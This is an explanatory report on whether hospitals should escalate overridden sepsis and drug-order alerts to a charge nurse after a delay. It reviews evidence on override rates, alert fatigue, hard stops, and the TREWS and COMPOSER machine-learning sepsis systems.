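# Escalating overridden AI clinical alerts: delayed notice to the charge nurse and clinician autonomy

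## Sepsis alerts, overrides and the charge nurse

A sepsis alert is a computer-generated warning that a hospital patient may have sepsis. The nurse or doctor who receives it can usually override it, which means explicitly deciding not to follow it. The hospital can leave the matter there or have the software notify a second person immediately. It can also let the override stand and have the software notify the charge nurse, who runs the ward for that shift, only if nobody takes further action within a set time. Supporters of this delayed notice say it protects the patient without taking the decision away from the clinician. No trial appears to have compared it with immediate notice after an override, so most of the evidence comes from similar arrangements.

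### Sepsis and time

The international guideline *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (2026) defines sepsis as life-threatening acute organ dysfunction due to infection and cites about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. *Sepsis in the hospital setting*, Martinez's training article for nurses, cites about 1.7 million adult hospitalizations a year in the United States, of which some 350,000 end in death or hospice care.

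How soon treatment should start depends on how sure clinicians are that the patient has sepsis. The Society of Critical Care Medicine (SCCM)'s *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) recommend antibiotics immediately, ideally within an hour of recognition, for patients who may be in septic shock, where blood pressure fails, and for those who probably have sepsis without shock. If sepsis is only possible and there is no shock, the team has up to three hours from first suspicion to investigate and, if still worried about infection, give antibiotics. If infection looks unlikely, the guidelines recommend holding off on antibiotics and continuing to monitor the patient. Kathryn Pendleton, who directs a medical intensive care unit, told CHEST Physician, in *Updated sepsis guidelines balance rapid treatment initiation, antibiotic stewardship*, that the panel had "backed off a bit" from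 giving everyone antibiotics within the first hour.

SCCM rates the evidence for all of these limits as very low certainty. One retrospective study of 5,072 patients with severe sepsis or septic shock linked higher mortality to antibiotic delays of 125 minutes and to blood-culture delays of 50 minutes. But a retrospective study can't fully separate the effect of a delay from the reasons for it.

The guideline's clock starts when somebody recognizes or suspects sepsis. A clinician who overrides an alert may have decided that there is no reason to suspect it, so if the override is wrong, the patient can lose time before the clock starts.

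### From vital signs to a warning

The simplest alerts apply a fixed rule to numbers that nurses already record. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi et al., 2021), the protocol for the SCREEN trial in five Saudi hospitals, describes one such alert. Staff log vital signs every four hours and level of consciousness every twelve. The software gives one point for a systolic blood pressure of 100 or below, one for a breathing rate of 22 or more a minute, and one for any drop below the top score on a standard consciousness scale. Two points within twelve hours set off the alert. Anyone can check this rule, known as qSOFA, by hand. SCCM now recommends against using it as the only screening tool and prefers other scores, including NEWS2, which English hospitals use.

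Developers of a learned model instead fit it to the records of past patients, which sets how much weight it gives each item, such as a lab result or the patient's age. The model usually produces a risk score, and the hospital picks the threshold that triggers an alert. Such a model can use far more than three vital signs, but the nurse who receives the alert may not be able to see why it fired. The message can look the same whichever kind of system sent it. Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, count both kinds as alerts and distinguish them from bedside monitor alarms, which come directly from a device measuring the patient.

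Neither kind can avoid false warnings because, as Martinez points out, the signs of sepsis also appear in other conditions. The usual measure is positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are for patients who have the condition. Suppose an alert runs on 1,000 patients, of whom 20 have sepsis. It fires for 100 patients, and 15 of those have sepsis, so its positive predictive value is 15%. This measure doesn't show the five septic patients the alert missed. A nurse who overrode all 100 alerts without looking at anyone would be right 85 times but would endanger the 15 patients who have sepsis.

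Numbers like these lead to alert fatigue, a decline in attention caused by numerous, repetitive or inaccurate alerts. AHRQ PSNet's *Alert Fatigue*, a primer from the US government's patient-safety site, cites a study in which primary-care clinicians received more than 100 alerts a day. It also cites 187 warnings per patient per day in one hospital's intensive care units, but these came from bedside monitors, which makes them alarms in Xie and colleagues' sense. Sending each ignored warning to a second person could cause alert fatigue in that person too.

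### Overriding, not answering and putting off

An alert may go unheeded because a clinician read it and disagreed (an override), because nobody opened it (a non-response), or because a clinician asked to see it again later (a deferral).

A clinician who overrides an alert has made a judgment that others can respect or question, and may have recorded a reason. A non-response contains no judgment, so there is little reason to wait out of deference, and the sensible next step is to find somebody who can look at the patient. If a clinician defers the alert, it should come back to the same person, and the hospital needs to limit how often that can happen. In SCREEN, a physician who answered "no" to possible sepsis silenced the alert for twelve hours, while "remind me later" brought the pop-up back the next time that physician opened the patient's file.

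Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, counted overrides and deferrals separately. Their alert notified primary-care doctors of high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, and a doctor had to accept it, defer it or give a reason for overriding it. Doctors overrode 59.6% of the 1,243 alerts and deferred 14.6%. The most common reason for overriding was that the doctor would repeat the blood pressure measurement, which is closer to checking the alert than to rejecting it. Eighteen of the 182 deferrals were by doctors who deferred again at a later visit. This was outpatient care for a chronic condition, so the percentages are weak evidence about sepsis alerts, but the same categories apply to them.

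Other researchers define an override differently. The drug-alert study *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* counts an override whenever the doctor leaves the order unchanged or enters the same prescription again within 48 hours. Under that definition, a doctor can override a warning without reading it, so published override rates may include unread alerts.

### What a charge nurse can and cannot do

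The American Nurses Association (2023) says charge nurses run one unit for one shift by handing out assignments, helping with questions about patients, and acting as a liaison between nurses and doctors. The National Labor Relations Board gave a more detailed description in *Oakwood Healthcare, Inc* (2006), when it decided whether charge nurses at a 257-bed Michigan hospital were supervisors under US labor law. The charge nurses there assigned nurses and aides to patients, monitored the patients on the unit, met with doctors and families, and followed up on unusual incidents. Some also had patients of their own. The job paid an extra $1.50 an hour. Twelve nurses held it permanently, and many others took turns, which on some units they arranged among themselves.

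The board found that the twelve charge nurses were supervisors because they used independent judgment in assigning work. According to the law firm Littler's summary of the ruling, the hospital did not hold them accountable for the tasks they delegated, so the board did not find that they "responsibly" directed other nurses. A charge nurse may therefore decide who looks after a patient without being accountable for how that nurse assesses the patient. Shtaih, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) report in *Impact of a charge nurse development program on nurses' confidence* that many nurses enter the role without formal preparation, chosen for availability or seniority.

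None of this authority extends to physicians. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires a registered nurse to supervise and evaluate each patient's nursing care, while its *Condition of participation* (2020) on medical staff makes the medical staff responsible for the quality of medical care. Hospitals base separate chains of command on this division. Dignity Health's *Chain of Command (COC)* (2018), the policy of a large hospital system, sends patient-care issues up through nursing and hospital management, and medical-staff issues up through division and department chiefs toward the chief medical officer. A nurse who disagrees with a physician is to speak to the physician directly first. The Washington Nurse's *Chain of command* (2023), written for nurses whose hospital has no such policy, likewise starts with the charge nurse but sends physician issues to the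 chief medical officer.

If a bedside nurse, the nurse assigned to the patient, overrides an alert, the charge nurse can repeat the assessment or give the patient to someone else. The charge nurse has less power when a physician overrides it, but can still ask for an explanation or take the matter to someone with medical authority. Under the American Medical Association's ethics guidance, physicians should take a nurse's concerns about an order seriously, explain the order, and modify it if appropriate. In a case Ring discusses in *Difficult Encounters*, a nurse's intervention led the chief medical officer to explain to a surgeon the risk of operating on a patient with severe heart-valve disease, and the surgeon canceled the operation.

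### The parts of an escalation pathway

An escalation pathway sets out who is notified next, after how long, and what that person may do. Sepsis care already has timed steps. Under *Quality statement 5* from NICE, which writes clinical guidance for England, a senior doctor should see a high-risk patient in person if the patient has not responded within an hour of initial treatment. That timer depends on the patient's condition, whereas the timer for delayed notification after an override depends on what the staff have recorded.

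The table lists the parts, with settings for an invented ward and patient, Mrs. Ames, who is 74 and had bowel surgery two days ago.

| Part | What it settles | On Mrs. Ames's ward |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What sets off the alert | Two qSOFA points |
| First recipient | Who must answer | Bedside nurse |
| Timer | How long the override stands before anyone else hears | 30 minutes from the override |
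| Cancel condition | What stops the timer | A new set of vital signs in the record |
| Second recipient | Who hears next | Charge nurse |
| Message | What that person learns | The readings, the override, its reason, and what is missing |
| Powers | What that person may do | Reassess, reassign, call a doctor or the rapid response team |

The thirty minutes is only an example. It matches the interval that NICE's *Over 16s (not pregnant or recently pregnant)* (2024, since replaced) recommended for recalculating the NEWS2 score of high-risk patients.

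- 14:00. A nursing assistant records a breathing rate of 24 and a systolic pressure of 98. That makes two points, and the alert reaches the bedside nurse's phone.
- 14:04. The nurse is with Mrs. Ames, who has just walked the corridor with a physiotherapist and is chatting normally. Her pressure was 104 that morning. The nurse answers that this is not sepsis, types "just walked, will repeat", and the timer starts. Nothing on the screen blocks the nurse from carrying on (a soft stop; a hard stop would).
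- 14:20. The nurse is on the way back when a patient in the next bay falls.
- 14:34. The record holds no new vital signs. The charge nurse gets a message: Mrs. Ames, sepsis alert at 14:00, overridden at 14:04, "just walked, will repeat", no repeat recorded.
- 14:38. The charge nurse takes the readings. The breathing rate is 26, the pressure is 92, and Mrs. Ames is unsure where she is.
- 14:40. The charge nurse calls the surgical doctor and the rapid response team, critical-care staff who come to a ward patient who is getting worse.

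If the nurse had recorded a second set of readings at 14:20, the timer would have stopped and the charge nurse would not have been notified. Immediate notice would have reached the charge nurse half an hour earlier, but it would also have gone out for every patient who really had just walked the corridor. At a positive predictive value of 15%, most alerts are false.

The cancel condition also has a weakness, because the software can only read the record. If a nurse goes back, finds Mrs. Ames well and forgets to chart it, the software still sends the message. On this ward, charting worse readings cancels the message even if the nurse then does nothing about them.

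Suppose a surgical resident had made the same override at 14:04. The charge nurse would get the same message at 14:34 and could still take the readings and call the rapid response team. Under Dignity Health's policy, staff are to make that call whenever a patient deteriorates, even if they are already going up the chain of command. If the readings were borderline, though, the charge nurse could not replace the resident's judgment with their own. They would have to talk to the resident and, if that failed, go to someone in the medical chain of command.

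The item in the last row of the table can decide the outcome. The malpractice insurer Coverys describes a deteriorating patient whose nurse told the charge nurse. The charge nurse tried once to reach the physician, got no response, and took no further action. The patient stopped breathing several hours later and died, and the autopsy found sepsis.

### Autonomy and surveillance

Supporters of the delay say that it preserves the clinician's autonomy, which can mean the freedom to decide without prior permission. At 14:04, the nurse needed nobody's approval. Clinical guidance normally leaves professionals this freedom. Under NICE's *Suspected sepsis in people aged 16 or over* (2025), professionals are expected to take the recommendations fully into account, but applying them is not mandatory. Immediate notice would also preserve this freedom, as long as the charge nurse had no veto.

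Autonomy can also mean having time to reassess before others are involved, which a delay provides. In the study by Samal and colleagues, doctors gave "will repeat the blood pressure measurement" as the reason for 283 of their 742 overrides. If sepsis overrides are often of that kind, half an hour gives the clinician time to reassess. But if most are outright disagreements with the alert, the clinician may see no reason to reassess, and the delay only postpones notice to the charge nurse.

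The remaining sense is freedom from penalty, which a timer can't provide because it depends on what managers do afterward. Dignity Health's policy prohibits retaliation against anyone who invokes the chain of command, but it doesn't offer the same protection to the person whose decision is being questioned. The policy also requires an event report each time staff use the chain, so a hospital that treated the 14:34 message as a step in the chain would create a report about an override that broke no rule.

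Critics can object that any notice, early or late, is surveillance. The charge nurse who learns of the override may also assign the next day's patients, and the labor board noted in its Oakwood decision that nurses can get "plum assignments" or "bum assignments". A nurse who expects a notice to go out after thirty minutes might call a doctor to be safe, or chart a hurried check to stop the timer. Either way, the notice would discourage overrides that nurses are formally free to make.

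The reply is that charge nurses already monitor the patients on their unit and would want to know about one with two warning signs and no repeat readings. But the software that sends the message also records the times. In SCREEN, where the charge nurse got the alert immediately, all nursing and physician managers had access to a dashboard showing how often and how quickly staff responded, with reports every two weeks. The protocol describes those figures as ward totals, not as scores for named nurses.

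## Drug-order alerts: how often clinicians override and how often they are right

Researchers have studied overrides longest in drug ordering. When a doctor enters a prescription, the hospital's ordering software checks it against the patient's allergies, other drugs, age and kidney function, and warns of any conflict. The warning is usually a soft stop, meaning the doctor can override it.

### Override rates

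In *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (2006), van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians override 49% to 96% of drug-safety alerts, a widely quoted range. They noted an exception for serious overdose warnings, which doctors in one study overrode only 27% of the time, compared with 93% for low-level interaction warnings. In another study, the override rate rose from about 50% to 75% over five years.

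Override rates in later studies are no lower. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies with average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) found a pooled override rate of 79.8% for drug-interaction alerts. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) found that prescribers at ten US sites overrode 91% of 3.1 million interaction alerts in 2016, with site rates from 65% to 95%. The highest recent figure is in *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research*, which reports that 98% of 850,672 medication alerts in 2023 were overridden.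 Pharmacists saw more of those alerts than any other group.

Clinicians override some alerts much less often. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers a warning for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of common painkillers. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 of these alerts, or 37%. They overrode 60% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before and 4% when the patient had not. Similarly, *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* reports that the odds of a clinician accepting an interaction alert were about 97% lower if the patient had already received the drug. A doctor who knows that the patient took the drug without trouble has evidence that the warning leaves out, though past tolerance doesn't guarantee that the drug is safe for the patient now.

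Van der Sijs and colleagues counted every unchanged order as an override, so their range may include warnings that clinicians never read. In one survey they cite, 22% of general practitioners admitted overriding interaction warnings without checking them.

### When reviewers check the overrides

Researchers usually judge whether an override was right by having pharmacists or doctors review the patient's chart against criteria drawn from guidelines. In the studies that Poly and colleagues collected, reviewers called between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. Reviewers within a study rarely disagreed, with a kappa between 0.79 and 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But reviewers in the same study applied the same criteria, and each research team had developed its own.

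One of the more careful studies followed patients in six intensive care units at a single institution. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Inappropriate overriding of EHR alerts linked to 6-fold increase in adverse events*, two independent reviewers judged 2,448 overrides and found 81.6% appropriate. The inappropriate overrides were linked to the sixfold increase in adverse events. Because the study was observational, some of that increase may be due to differences between patients rather than the overrides.

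In a study of outpatient care led by Karen Nanji, clinicians overrode 82,889 of 157,483 alerts, and about half of the overrides were appropriate, HealthExec reports. The share varied widely by alert type. Reviewers approved 92% of overrides of allergy alerts but only 12% of those for drug interactions and 12% of those for kidney function, according to Poly and colleagues. In Nanji's study of hospital inpatients, reviewers approved a higher share overall, about 60%, but just 2.2% of overrides of kidney-function alerts, according to Becker's Hospital Review. AHRQ PSNet cautions that this hospital used an older, homegrown ordering system.

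In the intensive care study, though, reviewers approved 87.5% of kidney-related overrides. The studies differed in their alerts, patients and criteria, and it's hard to tell which of these differences explains the gap.

The table lists override rates and reviewers' judgments, using figures from Poly and colleagues, Becker's Hospital Review and HealthExec. The last column is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that reviewers did not approve.

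| Alerts and setting | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several types, academic medical center | 96.2% | 84.5% | 15 |
| Dose, intensive care | 93.0% | 88.8% | 10 |
| Several types, intensive care | 88.5% | 81.6% | 16 |
| Kidney-related dose, outpatients | 78.2% | 29.4% | 55 |
| Several types, outpatients | 52.6% | About 50% | 26 |

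The outpatient clinicians in the bottom row overrode the fewest alerts but made more inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts than the clinicians in the top row, who overrode nearly every alert. The override rate is therefore a poor guide to the error rate, and a manager who used it to decide which of these groups to audit would choose the wrong one.

Most overrides don't lead to harm. Van der Sijs and colleagues found three studies that measured adverse events, which followed 2.3%, 2.5% and 6% of overrides. Of the two studies that also assessed whether the events were preventable, one found preventable events after 0.8% of overrides and the other found none.

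Following an alert can also be a mistake. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing. But it describes one alert that was meant to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery, and surgical infections rose after it was introduced. Studies of whether overrides were appropriate don't assess the alerts that clinicians accepted, so they can't show how often accepting an alert was a mistake.

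If a hospital notified a second person of every override, and its clinicians performed like those in the intensive care study, about four in five messages would concern overrides that reviewers would have approved. A delay would help only if it prevented a larger share of these messages than of messages about overrides that reviewers would have rejected.

### What causes alert fatigue

People often blame alert fatigue on heavy workloads or on seeing the same warning too many times. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested these explanations separately in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. They used the records of 112 primary-care clinicians at a network of health centers in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013. The records included about 1.27 million reminders, for things like vaccines and diabetes tests, and 326,203 alerts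 about drug interactions and allergies.

Clinicians' workload, measured by patients and visits, made no measurable difference to how often they accepted reminders. However, each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate. Each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats, meaning reminders the same clinician had already received about the same patient that year, was associated with a 10% lower rate. Both are relative changes, so a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would accept 14% with one more per visit.

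Ancker and colleagues also tested for desensitization, in which clinicians respond less to an alert as they get used to it. They followed six new reminders from launch, and responses peaked early and then fell for only one, a reminder about flu shots for older patients. They thought this was probably because patients seen late in the season had already had the shot elsewhere. Six reminders is a small sample, and an earlier trial they cite did find desensitization, with responses to alerts about recruiting patients for research falling from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

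The percentages above are for reminders. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, which left little room for the rate to fall further. The estimates also showed lower acceptance for repeated drug alerts, but they were not statistically significant after adjustment for other factors. Once a clinician had overridden a drug alert for a patient, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats.

The study was observational, and with more than a million alerts, nobody could check whether each repeat was useless. Still, it suggests that cutting repeats could do more to keep clinicians' attention than shortening their patient lists. For a sepsis alert, that would be a reason not to send the same nurse the same warning every time the patient's vital signs cross the threshold. An escalation message also repeats the alert, but it goes to someone who has not yet answered it.

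Relevance and timing also affect whether clinicians dismiss alerts. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described dismissing alerts that appeared when they had opened a chart for another reason.

### Blocking the order

A hospital could respond to frequent overrides by making alerts harder to override. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested this in a randomized trial at two hospitals. They chose the combination of warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which makes bleeding more likely in patients on warfarin. Doctors agree this combination is risky, and Penn Medicine quotes Strom calling it one of the "very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter."

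The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to a "nearly hard stop" or to usual care. In the first group, clinicians saw a pop-up message that the software could not process the order. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, they could get around it by entering one particular reason, prevention of a type of pneumonia, or by phoning the pharmacist. In the usual-care group, the order could go through, and a pharmacist phoned the prescriber about the drug combination.

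The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 111 of 194 alerts in the blocked group (57.2%) and 20 of 148 in the usual-care group (13.5%).

The block also delayed treatment that patients needed. Two patients got the antibiotic late and two got warfarin late, and International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports delays of up to three days. According to Penn Medicine, none of the four was harmed, but the hospital's ethics board stopped the trial after about six months. The board had at first objected to the trial because it thought the block would so obviously work that leaving the other group with pharmacist calls would be unethical.

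The trial is relevant because its usual-care group had a form of escalation, in which the prescriber kept control of the order and a second professional followed up. By the researchers' measure, this changed far fewer prescriptions than the block did. But the measure covered only the first ten minutes, so it would have missed an order that the prescriber changed after a later call. It also counted every abandoned order as a success, although some patients need both drugs.

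Other evidence suggests that stronger alerts change more orders. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital where mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped about 1%. The hospital used different alert levels for different problems, so these figures reflect the kind of problem as well as the strength of the alert.

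When a wrong alert blocks an order, any harm falls on the patient who needed the treatment. Escalating after an override doesn't harm patients whose clinicians were right, but it leaves the others waiting for a second person to step in. Strom's trial is a good reason not to block clinicians when the alert is often wrong, but it didn't compare early calls with late ones, so it doesn't show how long the second person should wait before calling.

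### Reasons and empty clicks

Many hospitals ask clinicians to give a reason when they override an alert. Van der Sijs and colleagues favored this because it makes the doctor think again and lets pharmacists and others see the reasoning. Asking for a reason can work well when the question is narrow. Stanford Medicine (2025) describes an alert that suggested switching patients from intravenous to oral medication and required a reason from anyone who declined. The most common reasons were that the patient couldn't tolerate oral medication or that an infectious disease specialist had advised against the switch. Clinicians accepted 23.2% of the 6,585 alerts, which led to more than 1,500 switches.

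General lists of reasons do worse. The ten sites that Wright and colleagues studied offered 177 different reasons in total, with as few as three at one site and 100 at another. Two sites required a reason for every override, and at the others clinicians gave one between 8% and 82% of the time. Seven sites offered reasons unrelated to drug interactions, such as "patient is NOT pregnant", and clinicians picked these 84,911 times. Wright and colleagues suspect that many users choose the top item or a random one to get past the screen. Earlier researchers found that when hospitals required typed reasons, some people entered a space or random characters.

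Even a careful clinician may choose an override reason that means little to the next person who reads it. AHRQ PSNet's *Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug–drug interaction alerts* (2011) summarizes a study in which 53% of prescribers gave no clinical justification for overriding a critical interaction alert.

"Will monitor or take precautions" was the largest category at Wright's sites, accounting for about 796,000 of the two million reasons given. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that such answers gave little information about alert fatigue. The answers are only promises, and at most sites the clinician had to order the monitoring separately, which is easy to forget. Poly and colleagues list "will monitor as recommended" among the reasons that reviewers accepted as appropriate, so some overrides judged appropriate may have depended on a test that the doctor still had to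 order.

A timer like the one on Mrs. Ames's ward can check whether a clinician has kept a promise of this kind. It is of little use when the override reason is "benefit outweighs risk" or "not clinically significant", because neither commits the clinician to any further action.

Clinicians also override alerts by leaving the decision to someone else, with reasons such as "defer to pharmacist" or "defer to primary physician". They used these reasons 52,886 times. Wright and colleagues note that the software does not necessarily notify the person named, so the prescriber may believe that a colleague has taken over when nobody has told that colleague. A hospital that wants to escalate overrides could start with these, because the clinician has already asked for a second person, and I see no obvious reason to delay notifying that person.

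### Using overrides to train the software

Hospitals can also use overrides to change the alerts themselves. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, propose treating each override as a preference. Developers already train chatbots on people's choices between two answers, and here the choice is between the software's recommendation and what the clinician did instead. A simplified version of their model is:

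P(clinician prefers own action) = σ(β × [value of own action − value of recommendation])

The function σ turns the difference in value into a probability. The number β sets how closely the clinician's choices follow that difference. If β were zero, both choices would be equally likely and the software would learn nothing from an override. Singh and colleagues give a higher β to clinicians the system estimates to be more capable in that area of medicine.

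They do this to avoid what they call suppression bias. Suppose a heart-failure drug is the right choice, but 70% of clinicians override the recommendation because they have never started a patient on it. Software that counted every override equally would rate the drug a poor choice and stop recommending it.

Overrides made in haste are harder to handle. Singh and colleagues sort overrides into five types: the clinician has information the software lacks, disagrees on the same facts, lacks time or staff, is following a local protocol, or lacks the skill to carry out the recommendation. They would give no weight to overrides caused by lack of time. But clinicians don't label their overrides this way, so the software has to infer the type from their past behavior, their colleagues' choices and any reasons they gave. A rushed doctor who clicks "not clinically significant" looks like an expert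 who disagrees. If the software confuses the two often enough, it stops making the recommendation, which also ends the overrides that could have revealed the mistake. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest showing some suppressed recommendations again.

The method is meant for chronic disease, where the same clinician sees the same patients for months and the outcomes come in later. The paper describes overrides in acute care, including overrides of sepsis scores, as one-off events with little context. It also says that the framework's predictions are still being tested. The design includes a dashboard that shows supervisors where each clinician's skills seem weak. A clinician who knows about the dashboard might accept more alerts just to look capable, which would mislead the software as well as the supervisors.

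### How far sepsis alerts are similar

Like drug alerts, sepsis alerts are easy to ignore because they interrupt, they are often wrong, and the clinician may know something that isn't in the record. Training alert software on past records doesn't eliminate false alerts. Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2012), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, trained software on the records of heart-surgery patients to flag treatment decisions that were unusual for a patient's condition. Fifteen critical-care experts reviewed 222 of its alerts and judged 25% to 66% to be true alerts, depending on the type of decision and how unusual it was.

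Sepsis alerts involve a different kind of decision, though. A drug alert appears while a clinician is writing an order and is meant to stop that order. A sepsis alert is meant to get someone to act, and it may go to a nurse who can examine the patient but can't prescribe antibiotics. A hospital can block a dangerous prescription, but it has no similar way to keep a patient from getting worse.

A pharmacist may also check a drug order, and a nurse usually gives the drug, so either could catch a bad override before the drug reaches the patient. After a clinician overrides a sepsis alert, there may be no second check until the next set of vital signs, unless the hospital arranges one. Escalation is therefore more valuable for sepsis alerts than the low rates of harm after drug overrides would suggest.

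Reviewers also find it harder to judge whether a clinician was right to override a sepsis alert. They can check a drug override against the patient's allergy list and the dosing guideline. For a sepsis alert, they have to decide whether the patient had sepsis at the time, often from signs that other illnesses share, and knowing the patient's outcome can bias that decision.

So the 49% to 96% range for drug-order alerts is not an estimate of how often clinicians dismiss sepsis alerts, and the figures on how often overrides are appropriate are even less applicable to sepsis. A drug override usually stays right as long as the patient's other drugs, allergies and kidney function stay the same. A nurse can be right to override a sepsis alert at 14:04, but by 14:34 the patient may have changed enough that the override should no longer stand.

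## AI sepsis alerts that clinicians can dismiss

Researchers have published detailed records of how clinicians responded to alerts from two machine-learning sepsis systems, TREWS from Johns Hopkins and COMPOSER from the University of California San Diego. Clinicians can dismiss either system's alerts in a few clicks, and neither team describes notifying anyone else after a dismissal.

### TREWS

Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, followed TREWS at five hospitals in the Maryland and Washington, DC, area from April 2018 to March 2020. TREWS estimates a patient's risk of sepsis from vital signs, lab results, notes and medical history. When the risk is high enough, an icon appears in the clinician's patient list, without a pop-up or a page. A nurse can review the alert first and pass it on if the patient has signs of a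 new or worsening infection or an altered mental state. A physician or an advanced practice provider, such as a nurse practitioner, gives the formal response.

Clicking the icon opens a page showing the measurements that went into the alert, with the most important ones starred. The clinician can then confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert, or defer it until more information is available (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022, *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*). Clinicians don't have to respond to the alert. Neither paper gives a time after which a dismissed alert comes back.

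TREWS screened 469,419 hospital visits and flagged 31,591 of them. Clinicians evaluated 53% of the alerts within an hour, 73% within three hours and 89% eventually; they never evaluated the other 11%. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. If the hospitals had notified a charge nurse about every alert not evaluated within an hour, they would have done so for almost half of all alerts, and clinicians later evaluated most of those anyway.

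Most dismissals were right. Henry and colleagues later checked the records for sepsis, defined as organ dysfunction together with orders that suggested a suspected infection. Their figures imply that clinicians dismissed about 17,600 alerts and that about 2,200 of those patients, or one in eight, had sepsis by this standard. A charge nurse notified of every dismissal would have heard about seven patients without sepsis for each one with it. Still, clinicians dismissed alerts for more patients with sepsis than TREWS failed to flag, which was 1,772.

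Some of those 2,200 dismissals may have been correct when the clinician made them. Clinicians recorded whether the patient had sepsis at that moment, but the later search covered the whole visit, so it would also pick up sepsis that developed afterward. The search could also miss mistaken dismissals, because if nobody ever suspected an infection, there would be no orders to find.

To study wrong dismissals more closely, the researchers narrowed the group to 2,463 sepsis patients whose alerts clinicians answered within three hours and who then had a substantial course of antibiotics, usually at least four days. Clinicians had dismissed 712 of these alerts (29%). They were more likely to dismiss an alert during an evening or night shift, or if the patient was younger, lacked key symptoms of sepsis or was severely ill overall. Emergency department staff and clinicians who had recently used TREWS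 were less likely to dismiss alerts. A hospital that didn't want to follow up every dismissal could start with the kinds that were most often wrong, such as those at night.

Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses at one of the five hospitals. All 20 had used TREWS for at least six months. They described it as a "second pair of eyes" and saw the diagnosis as their own responsibility. If they disagreed with an alert, they went with their own judgment. One emergency physician pointed out that the system "can't help you with what it can't see", meaning whatever a doctor notices at the bedside.

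Clinicians were more critical of the rule-based alert that TREWS replaced. One physician called it "irritating" because it kept prompting for another blood test even after the doctor had recorded that the patient didn't have sepsis. Several clinicians also worried that regulators might use such systems to standardize care even when the clinician disagrees.

When interviewers asked clinicians what would persuade them to act on an alert before symptoms appeared, one suggestion was to show them cases where a clinician dismissed an alert and the patient later turned out to have sepsis. A hospital could give clinicians that feedback without escalating any alerts.

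### COMPOSER

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) studied COMPOSER in two emergency departments. Every hour, the model estimates a patient's risk of developing sepsis within the next four hours. It labels a case "indeterminate" if the data look too unlike the cases it was trained on (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021, *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*). Boussina and colleagues put the resulting drop in false alarms at 75%.

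The alert pops up when a nurse opens the patient's chart, and it lists the main reasons for the warning. The researchers chose nurses because they open charts often, while an emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients at a time and not see the pop-up. The nurse can choose one of three answers or leave the chart without answering. "No infection suspected" keeps the alert from returning for eight hours, while "sepsis treatment/workup in progress" and "will notify MD immediately" keep it from returning for twelve.

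The two departments together had about 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. Nurses answered about 55% of them with "will notify MD immediately" and left 5.9% unanswered. With so few alerts, alert fatigue was unlikely. Choosing to notify the doctor gives the nurse access to a secure chat, but the paper describes no check that the nurse sent a message. Like "will monitor" on a drug alert, the answer records what the nurse intends to do, and it silences the alert for longer than a dismissal does.

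Among patients with sepsis, treatment time varied widely with the nurse's answer to the alert. For an 80-year-old man with a particular set of health scores, the study's statistical model predicted 14.5 hours from triage to antibiotics if the nurse answered "no infection suspected" and 7.7 hours if the nurse promised to notify the doctor. The same model implies about 28 hours if the nurse didn't answer at all. That estimate is based on few alerts, and the difference between a dismissal and no answer narrowly missed statistical significance, but it is consistent with the idea that hospitals should worry about non-responses before overrides.

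The answers didn't necessarily cause these differences. A nurse is more likely to call the doctor about a patient who looks septic, and the doctor is likely to treat that patient sooner, with or without an alert.

### Whether quick confirmation saves lives

The same problem affects the main evidence for TREWS. Its outcome study covered 590,736 monitored patients and focused on 6,877 with sepsis whose alerts came before any antibiotics. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* reports that mortality was 18.7% lower, in relative terms, when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. In the adoption study, Henry and colleagues found that the median time to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter when clinicians confirmed alerts promptly.

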